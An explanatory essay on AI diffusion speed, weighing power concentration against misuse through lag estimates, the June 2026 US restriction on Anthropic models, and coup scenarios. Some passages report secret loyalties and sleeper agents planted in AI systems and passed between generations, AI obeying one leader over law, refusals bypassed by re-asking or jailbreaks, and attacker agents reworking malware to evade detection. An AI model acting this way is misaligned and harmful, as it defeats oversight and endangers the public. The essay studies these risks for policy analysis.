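# Diffusion speed and the trade-off between AI power concentration and AI proliferation

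## What is AI diffusion, and why might its speed set two risks against each other?

AI diffusion is the spread of an artificial-intelligence capability from its first developer to other actors, by any route. The capability might be writing working software, finding security flaws in a computer network or coaching a novice through a laboratory procedure. The other actors might be rival companies, foreign governments, criminals or a student with a laptop. People who study AI policy disagree about how fast capabilities should spread. Some fear that a developer that keeps a powerful capability to itself for long will gain power that nobody else can check. Others fear that a capability that spreads quickly will help people who want to do harm. According to one common argument, a policy that reduces one of these risks increases the other.

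The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability first existing and a stated group having an adequate equivalent. A lag means little unless the group and the standard are specified. A figure for Chinese laboratories is no guide to terrorist cells, and a model good enough for a firm that wants cheap code may not be good enough for a spy agency. The lag also depends on the starting date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures from the first day a publicly available commercial model reached a given score to the day a model with that score became free to download. He adds that laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so his method understates the lag wherever a developer keeps its best system in-house.

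### Building, using and adopting

The ability to build an AI model, access to models that others have built, and the adoption of AI can each spread at a different speed.

Building a frontier model takes computing power, data, algorithmic know-how and skilled people, and few organisations have enough of all four. Access is much easier to pass on. A developer can sell it through an interface that the developer controls and can shut, or can publish the model's trained parameters, known as its weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Neither form of access teaches the user to build the next model, and access may even weaken the wish to, since a firm that can rent a good model has less reason to train its own. (Governments worried about security, and companies competing for the same customers, keep their reasons.)

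Access also comes in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits end to end without human help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company let selected security partners use its new model, GLM-5.3, and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. A period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does is a *defender-first window*.

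Adoption can lag far behind access. The Chinese developer DeepSeek caused a sensation with its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) maintain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, surely too sweepingly, that nobody did economically valuable work with it. By August 2026, however, they judged two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. One hosting company, Fireworks, was by then processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, double the volume of OpenAI's own developer interface at the end of March.

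The distinction matters because different risks depend on different kinds of spread. A group that wants to dominate everyone else needs to build the best systems, or at least run them at great scale, while a lone attacker needs only access.

### The routes

A capability can reach a new actor by at least five routes, often several at once. One is falling training costs. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, actors can afford to build models that were once too expensive for them.

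AI ideas spread through published research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, and that staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved. Teams who read the same literature may also reach the same result independently, in which case secrecy at one laboratory does little to delay the others.

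A newcomer can also use distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training its own model to imitate the answers. This saves much of the expense of working out how to produce them. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign actors of doing this covertly and said that the copies fall short of the original's full performance even where they look comparable on chosen benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this had been true some months earlier but was no longer consistently so, and pointed to the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If he is right, distillation closes more of the gap than the White House suggested.

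Theft skips training altogether. A thief who copies the weights has the model and needs only the chips to run it.

Open release produces the same result by the developer's choice, and nobody can reverse it. A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Users who have the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Users also benefit from open release, because they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and rely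 on a version that no supplier can change. Some safety research also needs the weights.

Some of these routes are easier to slow than others. Better security hinders theft, and a developer or a legislature can stop an open release, but no single actor controls the falling cost of computation.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

That uncontrolled route produces two cost trends that can seem contradictory. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes both in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the very best model keeps climbing, because developers spend what they save, and more, on bigger systems, while the cost of matching any level already reached falls steeply. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a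 couple of years later. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown have analysed the same falling costs more formally.

Some invented numbers show how the curves fit together. Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to build, and the cost of building it again drops to a third each year. If *C* is the first cost, *b* a latecomer's budget and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year, the latecomer can afford the capability after

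*t* = ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*r*)

years. With a budget of $10 million that is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. Now suppose that the cost of the frontier triples every year. A capability first built one year later costs $3 billion, and the same latecomer waits 5.2 years for it. So an actor of constant means gets every capability in the end and falls further behind the leader all the while.

In practice, well-funded rivals catch up much faster than this, because their budgets grow and they use the other routes as well. Once anyone publishes a model's weights, a newcomer pays only to run it. AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack cost roughly $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

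Toner uses the two curves to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is a policy aim that applies to whichever systems are the most capable at the time, such as knowing who can train them. A *fixed-capability target* is a policy aim that applies to one level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, however far the frontier has since moved. Export controls on chips make some sense for a frontier target, because a frontier cluster may hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't realistically stop someone from assembling eight in a basement.

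Toner compares AI to nuclear weapons. *Nonproliferation* policy tries to keep a capability from spreading, as nuclear weapons controls do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a version for AI that would track chips, lock down model weights and build in safeguards. Toner asks what nuclear controls would look like if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a trace of uranium. She concludes that the world should use the time before a capability spreads to prepare, and calls that period the *adaptation buffer*.

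The word "lag" can therefore mean either how far the nearest rivals trail the leader or how long a particular dangerous ability takes to reach anyone who wants it. The two may well rise and fall together, but a policy could change one and barely affect the other.

### The argument in premises

The trade-off runs as follows.

1. The longer the lag, the greater the chance that the leading developer, or a state behind it, turns its head start into *decisive power*: an advantage large enough to override all rivals, courts and voters. Well short of that point, a long lag favours *power concentration*, in which a small group holds power that others can no longer check.
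2. The shorter the lag, the sooner dangerous capabilities reach many actors, some of them hostile. This is *proliferation*, and it raises the risk of *misuse*, meaning people deliberately using AI to cause serious harm.
3. The shorter the lag, the more parties stand at or near the frontier, and the more of them must agree before any one of them can safely slow down or accept a costly precaution.
4. Total risk therefore depends on the lag. Lengthening it lowers the risk from misuse and from failed agreement and raises the risk of decisive power. Shortening it does the reverse.

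If *L* is the lag, total risk is *R*(*L*) = *P*(*L*) + *M*(*L*) + *S*(*L*), where *P* is the risk from concentrated power, *M* from misuse and *S* from a failure to agree on safety. As *L* grows, *P* rises and *M* and *S* fall, so a slightly longer lag reduces total risk only if *M* and *S* together fall faster than *P* rises. The premises do not determine how fast each risk changes, and they do not guarantee that the best lag lies somewhere between immediate diffusion and none. Adding the terms also assumes that one can measure the harm of a tyranny and a pandemic on the same scale, and that the three risks do not affect one another.

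Each premise depends on a condition. A head start yields decisive power only if it compounds faster than rivals can respond. Wider access raises misuse only where the *offence-defence balance* favours attackers, meaning that a capability helps attackers more than defenders when both have it. The need for many parties to agree is a drawback only if a lone leader would have used its freedom to be careful.

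### From openness to the "narrow path"

Bostrom set out most of the elements of this argument in 2017, although he examined openness rather than time. By openness he meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and insights as soon as practicable. He focused on two problems that extremely advanced AI would bring. The control problem is making systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is getting whoever holds them to serve the common good.

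He reasoned that openness gives everyone the same algorithms, so competitors differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the lead. A tight race is bad for control because, if making a finished system safe takes six more months of work, a team that does the work may lose the lead to a less careful one. A larger field is also more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. A precaution that makes the system run a hundred times slower fails for the same reason. But a tight race helps with the political problem, because one developer is less likely to capture the benefits. Elon Musk had defended the founding of OpenAI on this ground, saying that the best protection was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

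Bostrom's account is messier than the premises above. If computing power is the scarce input, openness shifts influence towards those who are already rich and powerful, because money buys chips. If chips are plentiful and one last algorithmic idea is missing, openness lets a small team add that idea to everyone else's work, which raises the chance that a small group takes control. Bostrom distinguished this kind of takeover from a "singleton", a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency that many people's wishes could shape, so someone might fear the first and want the second. He wanted a singleton because destruction might become easy while protection stays difficult. If anyone could engineer a ruinous microorganism, one of many independent actors would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose. He reached no overall verdict on openness.

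There was little to measure when he wrote, but large language models changed that. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, and over the next two years other groups tried to build an equivalent. PanGu-α, from China, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, appear to have fallen short of it, while Meta's OPT-175B, which its developers called comparable, came in 2022. The case also showed two problems with treating diffusion as a single speed that can be raised or lowered. First, shared research speeds up the leader as well as the followers, because no laboratory makes every discovery itself. Second, diffusion can be selective, since a government or developer might hold back a dangerous model while spreading the tools that make models safer to deploy.

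Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology brought the argument to a general audience in his April 2025 TED talk, *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025). He described two axes. On the first, "Let It Rip", society open-sources and deregulates AI, and every business and teenager gets the latest models. The probable result is chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, easier hacking, and new dangers in biology. On the second, "Lock It Down", a few trusted players hold the technology. The probable result is dystopia, with unprecedented wealth and power in the hands of a few companies or a surveillance state. Harris recommended a narrow path between them on which responsibility matches power at every level, and named product liability and whistleblower protection among the first steps. He did not estimate how likely either outcome is. Because he used two axes rather than a single line, his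 picture also allows for a world that suffers from both, with a few giants at the frontier and dangerous tools available to everyone.

### How long the lag is now

The main public estimate for hacking, published by AISI in July 2026, is that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI tested each open model on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks, then counted the months between its release and that of the closed model it matched. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a four-month gap in cyber ability, and a wider one overall. Newer cyber figures do not show the gap still closing. Barry's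 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further back than AISI placed GLM-5.2, while Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of abilities that Mythos Preview had introduced less than five months earlier. They differ because Barry compares index scores, while Fasano and colleagues look at a kind of attack. On general ability, Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka all put the best open models three to four and a half months behind. The gap for a single model can also depend on the measure. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general scale at release, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% in a UK-US test of cyber ability on which top American models averaged 76.2%.

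| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
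| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 175 days at release |

The best closed models have improved since most of these measurements were made. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed that test every time. In July, AISI had cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat even the jumps of the previous April.

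## How could slow diffusion give one actor decisive power?

Whether a head start of a few months or much longer could become decisive power depends on what its owner can do that nobody else can stop. In the past, would-be rulers have needed other people. A general planning a coup needs soldiers to carry it out and people to collect taxes afterwards, and any of them may refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. They consider systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. These abilities were far beyond those of any AI that existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

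### From a better model to a private workforce

The argument starts with the number of AI workers a leading company could run. Davidson and colleagues take a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an expert-level AI at once, day and night. They lean towards the upper end of that range because they expect AI research to reduce the computing power each copy needs.

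In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar, one of the report's authors, described a loop in which extra labour brings in money and money buys more labour. Today a billionaire has to find skilled people who are willing to do the work, and beyond a certain size an organisation stops gaining from new recruits. An owner of capable AI can pay for more computing power and run more copies. Eventually one company or country might account for 99% of the world's production, though Hadshar thinks that would need a large *intelligence explosion*, a fast loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

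A leader could also put the workforce onto military research. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a state with vastly superior AI might invent weapons that upset the strategic balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or might stop other countries from building powerful AI. Leading organisations could also gain power more quietly, through politics. Hadshar imagines them turning the public against their opponents and making deals that let them act freely.

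Checks on power weaken as AI replaces people. When AI does the work of a ministry, the civil servants who might have leaked a document or refused an instruction are gone, and a general strike loses its force if the economy can run without the strikers. The new ruler does not even need to keep the coup's supporters happy, because AI can replace them too. Davidson and colleagues fear that such a regime could last indefinitely.

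One actor could not gain decisive power this way if everyone had the same systems, because different groups could then keep one another in check. The leader's advantage therefore lasts only until others get equivalent systems, though the leader may use the lag to prolong it by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

### Three conditions that make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues call their three risk factors singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Here, an AI system is loyal to a person if it carries out that person's wishes even when that means breaking the law or acting against the institution that uses it.

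Singular loyalty means that AI systems are openly loyal to one person. A head of state, for example, might replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He could plausibly justify this, since in many countries the head of state formally commands the armed forces. The designers would also have to decide whom a military robot should obey if a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Commanders may distrust a machine that refuses orders based on its own reading of the law, but a machine that never refuses would also obey orders to carry out a coup. A war, or the fear of one, would leave little time to settle the question.

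A secret loyalty is a hidden instruction for an AI model to serve someone else's interests. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception basic and easy to discover. Planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably have noticed. If AI takes over AI research, there will be no human coworkers to notice. A chief executive could then tell the company's systems to build a successor that secretly serves him, and each generation could pass the instruction to the next until an army buys a product that carries it.

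Exclusive access means that a few people have much stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect this to develop both between organisations and inside them. Frontier training costs grow about 2.5-fold a year, which squeezes out less wealthy organisations, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security. Inside an organisation, safety rules may keep the strongest systems from the public and ordinary staff, while a chief executive may demand full access. Developers already use models internally for months before release. Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had not released it four months later.

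The conditions reinforce one another. In the report's fictional example, set in 2030, the head of a single US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has those systems plant a hidden loyalty to him in everything they build, and no outside body is advanced enough to find it. Eventually he orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

A leader could reach that point by exploiting a command structure that answers to one person, triggering hidden loyalties in AI systems, hacking the state's autonomous weapons or secretly building a robot force. AI could also assist a traditional coup or a slow dismantling of democracy, by finding weak points in a constitution or planning propaganda. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on legitimate use, audits for hidden loyalties, weapons from several suppliers, and limits on how many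 autonomous weapons one person may command. They would also share even dangerous capabilities with trusted parties such as auditors and legislators. They call the present risk "alarmingly high" but think these measures could make it very low. Their argument relies on scenarios and the history of coups, and nobody has yet observed its central mechanism.

A shorter lag would weaken exclusive access most directly. If competitors and governments have equivalent AI within weeks, the leader has little time to use its superior hacking or strategy. A shorter lag would affect secret loyalty indirectly. Auditors with AI nearly as strong as the developer's would have a better chance of finding a hidden instruction, and an army that can choose among several good suppliers would not have to depend on one. Those suppliers must be independent, however, because products built on the same open-weight model,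 or distilled from it, might all inherit one person's tampering.

Singular loyalty hardly depends on the lag. A president who wants AI that obeys him needs a willing supplier and control of purchasing, and he can have both when the rest of the world has equally good AI. A shorter lag may even help him by giving him more suppliers to approach. It would also put the same tools within reach of more autocrats.

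### Power without a coup

Hadshar gives more weight than her co-author Tom Davidson to power becoming concentrated without anyone seizing it. In the scenario she sketched for 80,000 Hours, a country like the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems. The large technology companies that run these systems have biased them in their own favour. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger state handouts, and voters accept the arrangement because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

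This scenario depends on people losing bargaining power. Labour gives ordinary people leverage because nobody can confiscate it and they can withhold it. If AI can do all paid work, that leverage disappears, even if everyone is fed and housed. Governments would also get their revenue from the AI sector, so they would have less reason to listen to citizens. Some call this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects some oil states.

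Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people would surrender political rights that earlier generations had spent decades fighting for. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she expected it to matter less and less. Her forecast assumes that AI keeps improving. If it stayed at its present level, she would worry about moderate concentration, which has historical precedents, but not much about extreme concentration.

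Some parts of this scenario depend less on a lag than others. Companies can bias the candidates' advisers without a large technical lead, as long as people use their systems. But Hadshar also expects big gaps between developers and slow deployment of the best systems, which would give a few organisations vastly larger workforces than everyone else. On this point, her scenario and the coup report both assume a large lead, but a large lead is not necessarily a long one.

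### Why months do not measure a lead

A six-month lead could be trivial or enormous, depending on how much AI improves in six months. One yardstick is the length of task a system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. Suppose that length doubles every *d* months. A leader who is *L* months ahead can then complete tasks that are longer than the follower's by a factor of

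*F* = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a six-month lead multiplies that length by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and a twelve-month lead multiplies it by 8. If the follower's best system can do a job that takes a person one day, the leader's can do one that takes almost three days with the shorter lead, or eight days with the longer one. The four-month doubling time is an assumption for illustration, and other values would change these results a good deal.

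| Doubling time of task length | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

A follower's delay can therefore shrink while the leader's advantage grows. Suppose that policy cuts the delay from twelve months to six, and that the doubling time meanwhile falls from eight months to two. The follower then trails by a factor of 8, up from 2.8, so the shorter delay would not be evidence that power is spreading.

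A leader's advantage could grow most dramatically when AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates, which is nine times the usual pace. On the four-month doubling time used above, three years contain nine doublings, so a rival four months behind would trail by a factor of 512. Davidson and colleagues compare this gap to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart. The 40% estimate implies that slower progress is more likely than not.

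The formula is limited in two ways. First, task length measures ability, and a factor of 2.8 may matter little in practice if both systems are good enough for a given job, but a lot if the job is just beyond the follower's ability, as AISI's hardest simulated network was for GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, the gap is temporary. If the leader's progress slows, a follower on the same path catches up a few months later, so the leader has to turn its advantage into something durable before then.

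### A lead in use: the US restriction of June 2026

A government can take control of a company's lead within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic had built two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both versions for every customer.

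The US Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that risk as his reason in the letter to Anthropic. Reuters saw the letter and described it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by iTnews.

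Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security executives and experts soon signed a letter supporting the company.

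Allied governments found that the United States could withdraw their access to Anthropic's models. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), which covered the week of the G7 summit in Evian, reported that the United States had refused Britain's request for an exemption. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would buy models that a foreign government could switch off overnight, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access. Macron also explored a compromise in which "trusted partners" abroad would get the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden withdrawal had hurt some allies' cyber capabilities.

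On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a chosen list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later it lifted all the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

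The affair fell far short of decisive power. American customers lost the models too, the company negotiated its way back within three weeks, and the stated purpose was to stop proliferation. But it shows that officials can decide who uses a frontier model without owning it or taking its weights. They also needed few people's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. He added that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) reported that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to major policy being made through private letters to single companies.

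The lag determined how much harm the order could do, because suddenly losing a service matters only when users have no good substitute. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, an ally locked out of Mythos 5 would have had a weaker but usable alternative that Washington could not switch off.

### What stands between a lead and power

To gain decisive power, an actor with a superior model also needs chips to run it and a way to build any weapon it designs. Computing power is very unevenly distributed. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, puts the US share of global AI infrastructure at 75%, China's at 15% and Europe's at less than 5%. If two rivals have identical models, the one with more chips can run more AI workers, so a lasting imbalance can exist even when the lag in models is short. The need for chips also constrains whoever has the best model. A small company with a brilliant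 algorithm and few chips could not deploy millions of AI workers without buying or borrowing computing power from someone who might refuse.

For power inside one country, Davidson and colleagues answer that a few battalions have historically been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Hadshar adds that plotters often win by controlling information, so that everyone else believes the matter is already settled. A leading actor with superior hacking and persuasion might therefore need very little hardware. This argument is much weaker for power over other countries. A foreign state with its own army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, does not surrender because of a rumour that it has lost. Most of the routes to world dominance that the report lists also require new weapons or years of faster economic growth.

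Even inside a country, three of the four military routes require the state to have put autonomous weapons into service already. Armed forces buy new technology slowly, as Qureshi pointed out to Hadshar, and established suppliers resist replacement. Hadshar replied that governments can move quickly under pressure, as they did with the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years. She also worries more about a military with no habit of testing AI than about one that adopts it at a moderate pace, because a long delay may end in a rush. She seems right about the danger of haste, but her second reply also implies that a lead does little for a military plotter until the rush begins.

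Strong democratic institutions might also survive. Norway became rich on oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions came first. Hadshar takes some comfort from this, but notes that oil provides roughly 30% of revenue in Norway, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share of revenue matters more than the institutions, there is no democratic precedent for a state that lives almost entirely on AI revenue. The figures cover only a few countries and cannot show which matters more. She expects governments to share some of the wealth, but probably little of it across borders, and she does not think money would replace the leverage people lose with their jobs.

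Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why the number of leading developers might grow. In their data, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did afterwards. Followers can sometimes catch up using modest computing power, and thieves may steal model weights. Davidson and colleagues think rising costs and accelerating research outweigh these reasons. Later evidence favours followers more than that judgement suggests, at least in hacking, where AISI's estimated lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026. That evidence does not settle what would happen after AI research becomes fully automatic, and a leader that keeps its best system private may give rivals no reason to hurry.

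States can also react to each other's leads in ways other than building AI, including threats and sabotage. In June, allies reacted by looking for independence. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argued that the order undercut Washington's hope of selling American AI abroad. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, that unilateral control may add to American leverage in the short term but push allies elsewhere over the longer term.

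The leader may lose its advantage slowly, because rivals need years to build data centres. Nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed tripling the European Union's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, but it had not yet confirmed how to finance the wider package. The scenario that Davidson and colleagues fear most unfolds in months. Slow construction therefore gives a large advantage to a leader whose chips are already running, though it hampers one that still has to build factories and data centres.

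## How does fast diffusion raise the risk of misuse?

Unlike a would-be ruler, a criminal needs only access to a capable AI system. Faster diffusion means he sooner gets one good enough to break into a hospital's network or talk him through an experiment. Nearly everyone else who gets access at the same time will do nothing harmful, so the danger depends on how many users there are and what share of them would misuse the system.

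### The arithmetic of many users

Suppose that *n* actors have a capability that could do serious harm, and that each has a probability *p* of misusing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one attack is

*A* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose each actor independently has a 0.1% chance, *p*, of carrying out an attack within a year. The chance of at least one attack is then 1% with ten actors, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of actors at first, then levels off. With ten thousand actors, an attack is practically certain, but adding more actors still raises the expected number of attacks, which is the number of actors times *p*. The expected number matters more for fraud and ransomware, which go on all the time, while the chance of even one attack matters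 more for an engineered pandemic.

The 0.1% is an invented figure, and nobody has a good measurement to replace it. It combines the wish to cause harm, the ability to do it and the luck not to be caught first. Diffusion mainly affects the ability, and someone who has wanted to cause harm for years may have lacked only the skill.

The value of *p* differs between actors. A thousand actors might be 999 hospitals and universities that would never attack anyone, plus one man who certainly would. Their average *p* is also 0.1%, but the chance of an attack is 100%, and adding another thousand hospitals would not change it. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some idea of who they are. *p* also changes over time, falling as defences improve and rising as tools become easier to use.

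Actors' decisions to attack are also not independent, because the same events influence many people at once. Suppose nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a war or a widely copied method raises everyone's yearly chance of attacking, *p*, to 1%. The average *p* is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of a thousand actors attacks in a given year is now only 10%, instead of 63%. In the bad year, however, there are about ten attacks. Ten attacks at once may do far more damage than ten spread over a decade, because the same emergency teams have to deal with all of them.

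A longer lag shortens the time in which many actors have the capability. Suppose ten actors have it from the start and a thousand get it after a delay, and each has a 0.1% chance per year (*p*) of carrying out an attack. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack is 99% if the delay is six months and 87% if it is three years. If defenders also have a measure ready at the end of the third year that cuts *p* to a tenth, the chances fall to 93% and 21%. Delay alone mostly postpones attacks, and it helps more when defenders use the time, which is why Toner wants an adaptation buffer. For hacking, that time is short. UK AISI put the lag for the open-weight GLM-5.2 at four to seven months.

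### What a provider can see

The way a capability spreads also affects how likely an attacker is to get caught. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, who writes about security and AI, says that until June 2026, hackers who wanted strong AI could set up fake accounts and coax a hosted model into helping, but the provider logged what they did. If investigators later caught up with them, the logs would reveal their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk kept many attackers from making full use of AI agents.

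Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 lets an attacker strip out the model's safeguards and run it privately on eight high-end chips, so no provider can monitor the attacker or close their account. He expects a black market in private access to such models to develop alongside the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to the state-backed hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Other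 cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for not publishing it. Some stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. Another broke into a software company and reached the data of roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

All these attackers used hosted models even though their activity could be logged. Some used a victim's credentials to hide their identity, including one who worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from someone else's software supplier. The deterrent Saxe describes is therefore weaker than he suggests, at least for attackers using stolen credentials. But his point about exposure still holds. Anthropic could reconstruct whom the attackers had targeted, how they worked and even what aliases one of them used. It could also cut them off and pass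 what it knew to the authorities. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no activity to examine.

The cases are weaker evidence of how much harm AI added. Anthropic calls this *uplift*, the difference between what an attacker does with AI and what they would have done without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. It says that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That is plausible for a lone criminal but less so for a Russian intelligence service, which already had plenty of skilled operators. Anthropic also picked the most notable and novel cases, so nobody can estimate from them how common misuse is or what *p* might be.

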